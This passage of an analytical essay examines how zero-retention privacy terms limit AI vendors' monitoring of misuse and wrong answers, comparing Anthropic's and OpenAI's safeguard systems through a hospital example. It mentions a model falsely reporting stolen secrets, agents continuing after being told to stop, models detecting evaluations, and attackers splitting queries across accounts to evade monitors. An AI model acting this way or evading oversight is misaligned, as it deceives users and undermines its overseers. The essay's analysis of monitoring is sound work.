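Clio and Urania both work on collections of conversations, so neither can analyse a conversation that the vendor has deleted. For a hospital with ZDR, the analysis would have to happen while the summary was still in the vendor's memory. The vendor could use a model at that point to answer a fixed question, such as whether the summary leaves out a drug on the list, and keep only the yes or no, much as it keeps a classifier's label. Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and OpenAI's Private Safety Processing look for misuse in traffic from customers with ZDR.

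Clustering is harder to do within a single request, because the software has to compare each conversation with many others. The vendor would need to keep at least a short description or an embedding of each conversation, and a hospital's lawyer might reasonably argue that a sentence describing a patient's question is still content. A yes-or-no label avoids that objection, but the vendor has to decide in advance what to check for.

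## Detecting patterns across requests without holding the data

A classifier that checks one request at a time can catch a user who asks outright for something forbidden. It is much less likely to catch someone who asks for small pieces over several days or from several accounts, because no single piece looks alarming. To connect the pieces, software has to compare new requests with old ones, and under zero data retention (ZDR) the vendor no longer has the old ones.

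### Evidence spread over many requests

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to try to spy on about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a few cases. Many of the requests looked like legitimate technical work, and their purpose became clear only when investigators put them together. By reading the text, the investigators also found mistakes by Claude, which had sometimes told the attackers it had obtained secret information that was actually public. An alert that gave only a category and a severity could have revealed the spying, but not those false claims.

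Attackers have since tried something similar on a larger scale. In *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, Abdullahi describes an operation, from Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. The attackers divided the work among several AI agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

A simple calculation shows how much the comparison can add. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of question is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary researcher. If each question counts as independent evidence, then after *n* of them the odds that the account belongs to an attacker are about:

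3^*n* / 100,000

| Questions compared | Chance that the account belongs to an attacker |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% |
| 4 | 0.08% |
| 8 | 6% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 12 | 84% |

No vendor would suspend a customer over a 0.003% chance, but most would want to investigate an 84% chance. An attacker who spread the 12 questions evenly over three accounts would lower the figure to 0.08% for each, unless the software could link the accounts. The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because an honest researcher who asks one such question will often ask several more.

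Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. Vendors and customers therefore have to agree on what the system retains and who holds it.

Software doesn't need this kind of memory to catch the wrong blood thinner, because any contradiction between the prompt and the summary would be within a single exchange. It would need earlier exchanges only to detect that the model keeps making the same mistake.

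### Anthropic's 30-day rule

Anthropic first dealt with the problem by requiring storage. From 9 June 2026, customers who wanted to use its Covered Models had to let Anthropic, or the cloud company that sold them the model, keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. Anthropic defines Covered Models as substantially more capable than earlier models and riskier if misused. It designated Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that day and has since added two later versions of each. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Fable is generally available and runs on the same underlying model with extra safeguards, especially for cybersecurity and biology.

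The rule affected organisations with ZDR but not consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept. Those organisations could limit the effect by turning storage on only in the workspaces that used the new models. For example, a hospital could keep summarising patients' records with an older Claude model under ZDR and plan its staff rotas with Fable 5 in a separate workspace. On Microsoft's cloud, the hospital would need a separate subscription.

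All the reasons Anthropic gave in June concern misuse. It named repeated attempts to get around the safeguards, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. In September it added the theft of business customers' login credentials, which is hard to detect without knowing what a customer's normal traffic looks like.

Anthropic also allows only a small group of approved reviewers to open the stored text, for example when the automated systems have flagged a conversation. The system logs each access, and the reviewers can't alter the log. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and get records of who looked at their data.

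The rule helped very little with wrong answers. A summary that names the wrong blood thinner would sit unflagged and probably unread in this log, as it would in any other.

### Customers who stayed away

In a risk report, Anthropic predicted that customers used to having nothing stored would dislike the rule, and that it could lose business over it, especially if competitors didn't do the same, according to Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Customers did complain, including on social media. Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

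One organisation that refused was the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests how well AI models solve unfamiliar puzzles. It keeps some of its questions private so that no developer can train a model on them. The DeepLearning.AI analysis reports that the foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed those questions. Anthropic says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission, but a secret test is still less useful once another company has a copy.

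The rule that let Anthropic learn more about misuse therefore also reduced the information the public had about the model's mistakes. Anthropic could run its own tests, but buyers would have to trust the results it reported.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI declined to follow Anthropic's lead and said on 19 August 2026 that it would keep offering ZDR for its most capable models. It also previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) directly contrasted the announcement with Anthropic's rule.

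With ZDR and PSP together, the customer keeps its prompts and outputs on infrastructure it controls, and OpenAI's automated systems look for patterns across related requests. If they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only the activity's category and severity. OpenAI may then act against the account. A customer that thinks OpenAI is wrong can investigate using its own records and choose which of them to send in an appeal. OpenAI said it was also developing a version in which it stores the text itself, encrypted with keys that the customer controls. Neither version covers consumer ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web.

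Gogia said the companies' disagreement in August was about evidence. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the vendor to hold only the alert and leave the case with the customer. He added that PSP detects abuse but is not a forensic record.

OpenAI began introducing PSP in September, but in late November only a small group of companies appeared to have it, and OpenAI had not announced a date for a wider launch, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian technology news report. By then OpenAI's developer documentation listed ZDR with PSP as an option and referred customers to a setup guide and a technical white paper.

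### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, less than three months after the 30-day rule took effect, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). The rule still applies, but the customer can keep the text in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys, and have its own staff review whatever the software flags. Anthropic explained that many customers must follow strict rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports, and already employ people trained and cleared to read it.

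Customer-owned storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options. A hospital that chose the storage but overlooked the review setting might still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged text, so its lawyers should check that setting. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the cloud provider bills the customer for storing and moving the data. Jon Turow, who runs safeguards for Anthropic's most advanced models, told Bloomberg that he expected these fees to be immaterial.

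Anthropic offered eligible customers temporary ZDR in the meantime, which fits poorly with its argument in the same announcement that analysing each interaction separately and then discarding it is not enough. Anthropic presumably judged these customers unlikely to misuse the model, and it kept the right to withdraw the arrangement. But even a reputable bank can have its credentials stolen, and Anthropic had given stolen credentials as a reason for storing data.

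EFS entered public beta on 23 November. Metz and Abdullahi describe roughly the following process:

1. The customer's prompts and outputs go into its own storage, and the system promptly deletes any temporary copies.
2. Anthropic's software scans the stored text for signs of sophisticated attacks.
3. If it finds something, it opens a "Safety Case", which gives the category of harm, the status of the case and the identification numbers of the flagged transcripts.
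4. The customer's security team reads the transcripts, decides what to do and reports back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also receives an alert and other metadata, but can't open the transcripts. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe had tried the system privately before the beta. Customers can use Amazon's or Google's storage, but at launch Anthropic was still planning support for its models on Microsoft's cloud.

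Accounts differ on who operates the scanning software. Turow said the cloud service does, while a Wells Fargo representative quoted in the September announcement said Anthropic does. The operator may depend on how the customer buys Claude. This matters to a bank because whoever operates the software is best placed to change what it does with the text.

Neither company says in its announcement whether the software can compare one customer's stored text with another's. Suppose an attacker has stolen credentials from three companies and sends four of the 12 suspicious questions through each. When Anthropic held all the text, its software could in principle have checked all 12 together. If the software scans each company's storage separately, it will check only four at a time and probably raise no alert. Anthropic could compare metadata between customers, but the most useful clue might be in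 the wording of the questions.

Moving the text also changes who might have to produce it in court. The DeepLearning.AI analysis notes that neither company had addressed whether someone suing the AI company could obtain logs held on a customer's servers. The answer would matter to a hospital that adopted EFS to keep patients' records out of a vendor's lawsuits.

### When OpenAI withdraws zero retention

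The companies differ less than they appeared to in August, because OpenAI can also withdraw ZDR. Anthropic's rule applies to particular models, whereas OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for particular customers, with advance written notice. OpenAI has two arrangements for doing this.

Under Private Retention with PSP, formerly called Eyes Off, OpenAI stores content in encrypted abuse-monitoring logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff don't read the logs unless the law requires it. The documentation indicates that OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests for automated review, so a hospital's summaries could be stored even if nothing in them looked suspicious.

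OpenAI reserves Safety Retention for cases where it considers storage reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then keep content that its classifiers flag as possible policy breaches, and the customer's retention otherwise stays the same. Safety Retention therefore probably stores less text than Private Retention, but OpenAI's staff can read what it stores.

Hospitals that have signed OpenAI's health-records agreement can keep processing patient data under either arrangement, as long as they use eligible features. ZDR covers audio transcription but neither of these arrangements does, so a hospital transcribing doctors' dictation would have to ask which terms applied to the recordings.

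The table compares all five arrangements, with every customer option in EFS turned on.

| Arrangement | Where content sits | Who holds the keys | What software reads | Who reviews flags | What the vendor learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 30-day retention | With Anthropic, or with the cloud company on Amazon's and Google's own services | Eligible customers can add their own | Prompts and outputs over 30 days | A few approved reviewers | The flagged text, where Anthropic does the review |
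| Anthropic, EFS | Customer's cloud account | Customer | A rolling window of prompts and outputs | Customer's staff | An alert, metadata and the customer's report |
| OpenAI, ZDR with PSP | Storage the customer controls | Presumably the customer | Related prompts and outputs | Customer's staff | Category and severity |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with PSP | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer, according to the August preview; the developer documentation does not specify | Flagged content and a sample of requests | Software; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | Presumably category and severity |
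| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI's infrastructure, for flagged content only | Not specified | Each request, to decide whether to flag it | OpenAI's staff | The flagged text |

OpenAI's usual exception for images that may show child sexual abuse applies to all three of its arrangements.

### Reading encrypted text

Even if a vendor promises that its staff can't see a customer's text, its systems may still read it. Software needs readable text to look for an attack, so at some point it must decrypt what the customer has stored.

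OpenAI's documentation for a different product, Enterprise Key Management, describes how this can work when the customer holds the keys. OpenAI's system encrypts the text with a data key and stores only an encrypted copy of that key, which comes from a key-management service in the customer's own cloud account. To read the text, the system sends the encrypted copy to that service, which returns the usable key if the customer's settings permit it. The system then decrypts the text. OpenAI keeps the usable key in memory to avoid requesting it each time, but never writes it to storage.

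PSP may use a similar method for text that OpenAI stores. This would protect the text well against a thief who copied the disks, who would get only scrambled data and an unusable key. The customer could also cut off OpenAI's access by withdrawing permission, though perhaps not instantly if a usable key was still in memory.

It offers less protection against the people who control the software. An employee who could change the program might add a line that copied the text elsewhere after decryption. Vendors guard against this with internal approvals, access restrictions and audit logs, which customers have to take on trust. The DeepLearning.AI analysis pointed out in early September that neither company had published an independent audit of its design, and Gogia thinks PSP is harder to verify than to build.

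### Trusted execution environments

Hardware can replace some of that trust. A trusted execution environment is an area of a computer that runs a program in isolation from everything else on the machine. The chip encrypts the memory the program uses, so even an administrator with full control of the computer can't read it.

The customer also needs to know which program is running inside, and the chip can prove this through remote attestation. When the program loads, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its code and signs the fingerprint with a secret key built into the hardware. The customer's key-management service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with those of programs the customer has approved. If it matches one, the service releases the key that decrypts the text. If an employee has added a line that copies the text elsewhere, the fingerprint no longer matches and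 the program never gets the key.

Companies can buy the necessary hardware today. *OpenPcc* (2026) describes an open-source prototype that serves language models inside protected environments on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for AI. Both chips have to provide attestation because the text passes through both.

OpenAI says it uses this approach for a newer product, Private Inference. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a closed test on 25 November. Private Inference aims to hide prompts and answers from OpenAI even while the model processes them, much as Apple protects the Siri requests it handles in the cloud. OpenAI sells it and PSP as parts of one package, but didn't say in its August preview that PSP itself uses trusted execution environments. In the abstract of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy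 infrastructure, argues that confidential computing and remote attestation can support strong safeguards against misuse, but he doesn't say that PSP depends on them. Anthropic didn't mention trusted execution environments in its September announcement of EFS either, and Turow describes EFS as relying on customer-held keys and the cloud provider.

If a vendor did use them for misuse monitoring, somebody would have to inspect code that the vendor has good reason to keep secret. Attestation shows a customer that the approved program is running, but somebody still has to read the code and decide whether to approve it. Attackers who saw the code could learn what it looks for. The vendor may also want to change the code quickly when a new kind of attack appears, and every change produces a new fingerprint that customers would have to approve. Tetali lists software updates among the unsolved problems,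 along with appeals and incidents. To address this conflict, customers could rely on an outside auditor who inspects each version confidentially.

Hardware of this kind can't make the program's judgements any better, so an attested misuse classifier would still ignore the wrong blood thinner.

### Whether any signal reports a wrong answer

The software behind EFS looks for attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and for signs of stolen or leaked credentials. For PSP, OpenAI's examples include people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise threats as routine research. An ordinary wrong answer fits none of these descriptions, and neither announcement includes an offer to report one.

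Alerts about agents that exceed their authority come closest to error reports. OpenAI gives the example of a system that continues to act after the user has told it to stop. The fault in that case lies with the model rather than the customer, so the vendor would learn of an error from the alert. Anthropic also gave autonomous misbehaviour as a reason for building EFS, and press coverage of the beta, such as Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), emphasised it.

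Suppose the hospital has an agent that reorders medicines. If the agent keeps placing orders after a pharmacist tells it to stop, PSP might raise an alert. If it misreads the stock list and orders the wrong strength of blood thinner, it could do far more harm than a few surplus orders would. But it would still be doing the job the hospital gave it, and the signals OpenAI has described wouldn't cover the mistake.

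Even when an agent triggers an alert, OpenAI learns only its category and severity. Its engineers could count these alerts and notice if the number rose after a model update. To find out why the agent ignored the pharmacist, they would need the transcript, and the hospital would have to decide to send it.

Anthropic should also learn about some of its own software's mistakes through EFS. A hospital's microbiologists might ask enough questions about dangerous bacteria to trigger a biological-weapons flag. If the security team reads the transcripts and reports that the work was legitimate, Anthropic learns that the flag was a false alarm. It won't learn this way about real attacks that the software missed, because nobody opens a Safety Case for those.

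For ordinary errors, EFS probably helps the customer most. Even a hospital that never turned on content logging would have a month of prompts and outputs in its own cloud account. A pharmacist who noticed the mistake about the blood thinner after a week could look up the prompt and see whether the drug was on the list. The hospital would have this record because of a rule about cyberattacks, and its IT department might not think to tell the pharmacists about it.

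The same software could in principle also check answers. It already reads both the prompt and the output, so it could compare the drug names in them. The hospital could receive the transcript number of each suspect summary, and the vendor could receive a count. However, Abdullahi reports that Anthropic uses EFS data only for automated safety monitoring, so the hospital and Anthropic would first have to agree on whether a wrong drug counts as a safety problem. They would also need to send the cases to someone other than the security team, whose members probably don't know how to recognise a missing anticoagulant.

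## What is gained and lost when the vendor cannot look

The worry about privacy and hidden errors amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. Vendors find some errors only by examining real content.
2. Privacy terms take that content away from them.
3. The terms take away most where errors cost most.
4. Nothing else supplies the lost information.

If all four hold, privacy terms raise the risk that high-stakes errors go undetected. This argument is about wrong answers; for misuse, vendors have already built partial replacements for the missing logs, such as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and Private Safety Processing.

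### Text that vendors rarely check

Privacy terms can hide some errors from vendors, even though better tests, metadata and users' reports would have exposed most of the faults in the vendors' own postmortems without anyone reading private conversations. For example, a model might drop a drug whenever a record contains two medication lists. Testing before release is a poor way to find such errors. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) notes that models in real use do not always perform as they did in tests, however rigorous, and that some models can detect when they are being evaluated. The paper draws on 87 papers and on three workshops with more than 200 experts, held by a centre within NIST, the American standards institute. A model that detects a test may behave differently in it, so an invented record might not bring out a mistake that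 a real one would.

A stronger objection is that vendors rarely check this text for wrong answers anyway. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) reports that when Anthropic made 30-day retention compulsory for its strongest models, it promised to use the stored text only for safety. Its monitoring exists to enforce its usage rules, and Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* counts 1.45 million banned accounts in the second half of 2025. So when a customer refuses storage, the vendor mostly loses the option of searching past answers for a newly reported mistake, provided its terms allow that use.

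Privacy terms hide more of the AI use in hospitals, banks and armies than in shops, though vendors can see plenty of dangerous consumer chats, including those about suicide. Those chats can't replace the hidden ones, because an error that depends on a full patient record will seldom occur in them. Some hospital work does end up in consumer chats. Rao and colleagues note that staff with an approved AI tool may still take certain questions to their personal accounts. The vendor may then have a doctor's question without knowing that a doctor asked it, which makes it hard to judge how much depends on the answer.

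### The hospital reads its own log

The weakest part of the argument is its claim that nothing else supplies the lost information. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes three kinds of data about a model in use: how customers integrate it, how people use the resulting applications, and what effects and incidents follow. A vendor's log contains little about effects, which the hospital is better placed to discover.

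The hospital's pharmacists could therefore check a sample of summaries from the hospital's own log. At ten minutes each, 300 summaries would take 50 hours, which the hospital would pay for. Unlike a vendor's reviewer, a pharmacist can open the patient's actual record and so can catch an out-of-date medication list.

Some of the tools exist. OpenAI lets Enterprise and Edu customers export logs from their ChatGPT workspace, but it designed the export for systems that find legal evidence, data leaks and security threats. It keeps these logs for 30 days, so a hospital that wanted a longer record would have to download them continuously. A pharmacist would also need a way to match each conversation with a patient's file. Even then, checking live outputs requires correct answers, which Rao and colleagues found are often late, expensive or unavailable.

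This kind of review exposes doctors as well as patients. *Tracing the Messy Middle* (2026), which proposes a method for analysing coding agents' transcripts on the customer's side, warns that managers could use counts of turns and retries to rank their staff. It recommends opt-in collection, a minimum group size, limits on how long the customer keeps raw transcripts, and a ban on using the figures to rate individuals. These rules are sensible, but the minimum group size could hide a fault that affects only three doctors.

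None of this reaches the vendor unless the hospital reports it. Rao and colleagues give several reasons why it might not: logs may contain personal data that the hospital can't legally share without consent, companies have little incentive to report incidents, and one workshop participant was unsure where to report a model's behaviour as opposed to a security flaw. A hospital that reports a wrong blood thinner also creates a written record that a patient may have been injured.

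### Tests that return only a score

The hospital could instead run a test the vendor wrote and send back only the result. The test might have the model summarise 1,000 past records, compare the drug names in each summary with those in the record, and count the omissions. The hospital could run it under zero data retention (ZDR). The vendor would pay to write the test, and the hospital would pay to run it and to have pharmacists confirm the right answers.

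Such tests are well suited to checking updates. Suppose the old version of the model omits a drug from 4 of the 1,000 summaries and the new version from 12. If the versions were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that wide about 8% of the time. One hospital's scores would therefore justify a closer look but probably not withdrawing the update. If ten hospitals reported the same figures, the totals would be 40 and 120, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

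The American defence department's own tests of Claude already work in a similar way. But the vendor can learn from a score only how often the system makes errors, not why. If a test finds twelve omissions, the vendor can't tell that all twelve records contained two medication lists unless somebody thought to have the test count those records separately.

A score can also leak information. If the vendor's program counted the patients with a particular name and a particular disease, an answer of "1" would disclose a diagnosis. The hospital would have to read the program before running it and refuse tests that cover only a few people.

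### Invented patients

A vendor can also pay pharmacists to write fictional records modelled on a hospital's work. It then has the prompt, the output and the right answer without exposing any real patient's data, and it can repeat the test on every version of the model.

Invented cases can reveal more errors than their writers expect. Suppose the pharmacists list 20 features that a record may have, such as a second medication list, a missing date or a scanned letter. Testing every combination would take 2^20 records, or just over a million. But eight carefully chosen records are enough to include, for any two features, a case with both, a case with neither and a case with each one alone. The vendor could therefore use only eight records to discover that the model fails when two particular features occur together, although it would have to run each record many times because the output varies.

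The eight records can't show the effect of a feature that nobody listed. They also bypass the hospital's own software, so they wouldn't show that the software cuts off long medication lists. And the vendor can't use them to estimate how often an error occurs in practice, because the pharmacists choose how many records have each feature.

Invented cases work best when combined with the hospital's own review. A pharmacist who finds the wrong blood thinner can tell the vendor that the record contained two lists with different dates, without sending anything about the patient. The vendor can then write 100 fictional records with that feature and measure how often the model fails on them. This could let the vendor fix an error found at a hospital with ZDR without seeing any real transcripts.

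### Discounts for transcripts

Vendors also offer free usage in exchange for real content. In December 2024 OpenAI began giving organisations up to 11 million free tokens a day on traffic they agreed to share. It had planned to end the offer after three months but kept extending it. OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs* describes the current version, which gives eligible customers up to 1 million free tokens a day on larger models and 10 million on smaller ones, or a quarter of those amounts for customers in the lower usage tiers. Customers can share a single project and keep the rest private.

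OpenAI says its uses for shared data include measuring model quality, a purpose that abuse-monitoring logs normally don't serve. It also offers up to seven free evaluation runs a week to customers who share their evaluations. Shared evaluations may be more useful than ordinary transcripts for finding errors, because an evaluation usually includes a way to judge whether the answer is right.

Anthropic's programme covers only Claude Code. Anthropic offered participants a 30% discount in 2025 but ended it on 31 July that year. Its *About the Development Partner Program* now asks organisations to share their sessions but mentions no discount. Anthropic keeps the sessions for up to two years, even if the organisation leaves the programme, and tells all members that their organisation has joined.

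Neither vendor lets ZDR customers take part in these schemes. OpenAI also excludes Enterprise customers from sharing ordinary prompts and outputs, and asks everyone else to leave out sensitive or confidential information. Vendors are therefore paying for more of the kind of text they could already get. Participants in the NIST workshops worried about the "streetlight effect", the habit of searching where data are easy to find. A vendor that relied on paid transcripts would be vulnerable to it, and would probably learn a lot about errors in code but almost nothing about errors in answers about blood thinners.

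Larger payments might not help much with hospitals, because a discount in return for patients' records could count as a sale of those records, which American health-privacy law generally forbids without each patient's authorisation.

| Substitute | Who pays | What reaches the vendor | What it can catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review by the customer's experts | Customer | Nothing, unless the customer reports it | Errors that only the customer's records or later events reveal |
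| Tests that return a score | Vendor for the test; customer for running it and confirming answers | A count, perhaps for each version of the model | Known faults, and deterioration after an update |
| Invented cases | Usually the vendor | Full text and the right answer | Faults linked to features that somebody listed |
| Shared transcripts | Vendor, through free use or discounts; sometimes nobody | Full text, mostly of less sensitive work | Faults visible in the text, such as broken code |

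### One error at each of 40 hospitals

Suppose a fault produces one wrong summary a month at each of 40 hospitals. A hospital that notices will see an isolated slip and have little reason to suspect the model. A vendor that held all 40 transcripts could in principle find the pattern. None of the substitutes for vendor access can reveal it unless somebody collects the results.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) supports a system in which both developers and users report incidents, similar to the systems governments already use for medical complications and equipment failures. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) distinguishes existing incident databases, which collect separate events, from Anthropic's Clio, which looks for unknown patterns in the use of one model. Pooling many people's reports about the same model would combine some features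 of both. But somebody has to notice an error before reporting it, and Rao and colleagues add that users may not report errors if the process is burdensome or they don't know it exists.

Governments can also look for danger without reading anyone's conversations. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, covers 177,436 publicly available tools that AI agents can use, such as programs for sending email or trading shares. Stein used download counts to estimate how popular many of them were, and American occupational data to estimate the stakes of the tasks they support. Tools that let an agent change something, and not just read or analyse it, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Most of these tools supported medium-stakes tasks, but tools for financial transactions were growing quickly, and Stein tracked them in a trial with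 Britain's financial authorities.

A regulator could use this method to learn that agents were starting to handle payments before any bank disclosed it. The method can't show whether an agent paid the wrong person. Stein could see downloads but not whether anyone used the tool afterwards, and a hospital's private tool for ordering medicines would not be in his data.

It is too early to say how much of the lost information these methods together recover. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) says that nobody has yet validated a method for monitoring AI after deployment, and warns against treating missing data as an absence of harm. These methods probably work well for errors that a customer has noticed or a tester has imagined. They work badly for unexpected faults that few people at any one customer encounter, so the argument still holds for those faults,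 but only for a vendor that would have searched its logs for them.

### What restriction protects

Restricting what vendors keep can prevent serious harm. In July 2026 a researcher found that Grok Build, a coding assistant from SpaceXAI, was sending customers' entire code repositories to storage the company controlled. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that the company promised to delete the data, but that developers whose code contained passwords or access keys might have to replace them. Someone who stole a hospital's database password could do much more damage than a single wrong summary would.

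The amount of data at risk grows with the retention period. A hospital group that sends 1,000 summaries a day has about 30,000 in the vendor's storage at any time under a 30-day rule, and about 3,000 under a three-day rule. A court can demand whatever the vendor still holds, as one did with millions of ChatGPT conversations. Shorter retention reduces what a thief or a court can take, but under the three-day rule, if a pharmacist notices a mistake after a week, the vendor will already have deleted the summary.

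Privacy may also improve answers by making people more candid. The patient who asks about ibuprofen might leave out that she drinks heavily if she thinks a stranger could read it, and a doctor might hesitate to type "I may have given the wrong dose". The vendor would have a complete log, but the model would have answered without facts that matter. Vendors would struggle to measure this effect because they can't see what people decided not to write.

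Regulated customers can also argue on safety grounds that refusing them private terms can keep them on worse models. Suppose a hospital produces 100,000 summaries a year, and an older model would make 200 mistakes in them while a newer one would make 100. If the vendor offered only the older model under ZDR and insisted on storing data from the newer one, a hospital that needed ZDR would have 100 extra mistakes a year in its patients' summaries. Log review could make up for that only if it led the vendor to prevent at least as many.

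### When hospitals leave

Compulsory retention can reduce what a vendor sees. Suppose 100 hospitals each send a vendor 10,000 requests a month, of which 6,000 are routine and run on default terms, while 4,000 concern patients and run under zero data retention (ZDR). The vendor then requires 30-day storage for all requests. It can now see every request from the hospitals that accept, but none from those that move their work to a published model on their own servers. If more than 40 hospitals leave, the vendor sees fewer requests than before.

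| Hospitals that leave | Routine requests stored | Patient requests stored | Total stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 600,000 | 0 | 600,000 |
| 20 | 480,000 | 320,000 | 800,000 |
| 40 | 360,000 | 240,000 | 600,000 |
| 50 | 300,000 | 200,000 | 500,000 |

The vendor stores more text than before if fewer than 40% of hospitals leave, and less if more do. When hospitals are the same size and have the same mix of work, this break-even rate always equals the share of traffic that was hidden before the rule. A vendor whose customers hid 10% of their requests would therefore store less text once more than 10% of those customers left.

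The total can mislead, however. With 50 hospitals gone, the vendor stores less text overall but has 200,000 patient requests where it previously had none. That could be an improvement for finding medication errors. Hospitals could also move only their patient work and leave the routine requests in place. The vendor would then lose none of the text it used to store.

Storing a summary doesn't mean that anyone checks it. Suppose hospitals notice and report 2% of the model's medication errors whatever the privacy terms, and the vendor also checks a share *r* of the patient summaries it stores and recognises every error it reads. At a hospital that stays, the chance that an error reaches the vendor is 0.02 + 0.98*r*. At a hospital that leaves, it is zero, because the hospital no longer uses the model. The break-even departure rate is then:

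1 − 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98*r*)

The rate is about 33% if the vendor checks 1% of the summaries and about 83% if it checks 10%. If it checks none, the rate is zero, and every departure reduces what the vendor learns about its errors. Anthropic's 30-day rule is closest to this last case, since the company stores the text only for safety purposes.

The hospitals that left would still make mistakes, but with a model that its developer can't monitor by default. Participants in the NIST workshops described published models as "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". If the developer discovered that its model leaves out drugs, it could publish a better version but couldn't remove the old one from a hospital's servers.

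Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under the 30-day rule, but they could keep using older Claude models with ZDR or buy from OpenAI instead of running models on their own servers. A vendor is most likely to push customers to self-host if its rule covers every model and its competitors adopt the same rule.

### Who should hold the evidence

Customers can argue that the text should stay with the people who can judge it. A hospital employs pharmacists, has the patient's record and answers to the patient if something goes wrong, whereas a vendor's engineer may not notice that an anticoagulant is missing. Letting another company hold the data also creates work. Anthropic's business customers told it that they would have to notify all their own customers and update their contracts.

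Vendors can reasonably reply that no hospital can see what happens at the other 99. A vendor can also repair a fault for everyone at once, including customers too small to employ a reviewer. But this justifies storing hospitals' text only if the vendor looks for wrong answers. A vendor that wanted the text for this purpose would have to say so in the contract, hire people who can judge the summaries, and report what those people find.

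A privacy advocate could reasonably demand that vendors do this first with the text they already have. The patient signed neither the hospital's contract nor the vendor's, and she bears the risk if somebody steals her record. After she has lost any chance to object, a new policy or court order can also change what a company may do with stored text. Forrester went further, calling safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" adjacent concepts because the 30-day window coincided with a White House framework for sharing new models with the government before release. That link is weak because the framework covers models, not customers' conversations, but a bank's lawyers might still ask about it.

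Safety researchers have reason to distrust an arrangement that leaves the evidence with either company, since a vendor may not want to publish its error rate or a hospital the injuries to its patients. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that most rules assign monitoring to the organisations that build or deploy a system, and that these organisations can work only with the data they have. It argues that users, auditors and incident-tracking bodies must contribute too. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) asks cloud providers to give researchers "minimal yet sufficient observability signals" without revealing how a model works inside. The paper is mainly about security threats, but it would make sense to ask for the same signals about errors. A count of the summaries checked and the mistakes found for each version of a model would reveal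 little about any patient.

Someone has to pay to check for errors. One participant in the NIST workshops said that building monitoring features requires customers' support, because customers otherwise have no incentive to pay extra for them. A hospital that has its pharmacists spend 50 hours checking pays for all of that time, even though every other customer of the same model also benefits if the vendor fixes the errors they find. Vendors could share the cost by paying for error counts. OpenAI already gives away evaluation runs in return for evaluation data, and it could offer hospitals with ZDR free use of a model in return for an error count.
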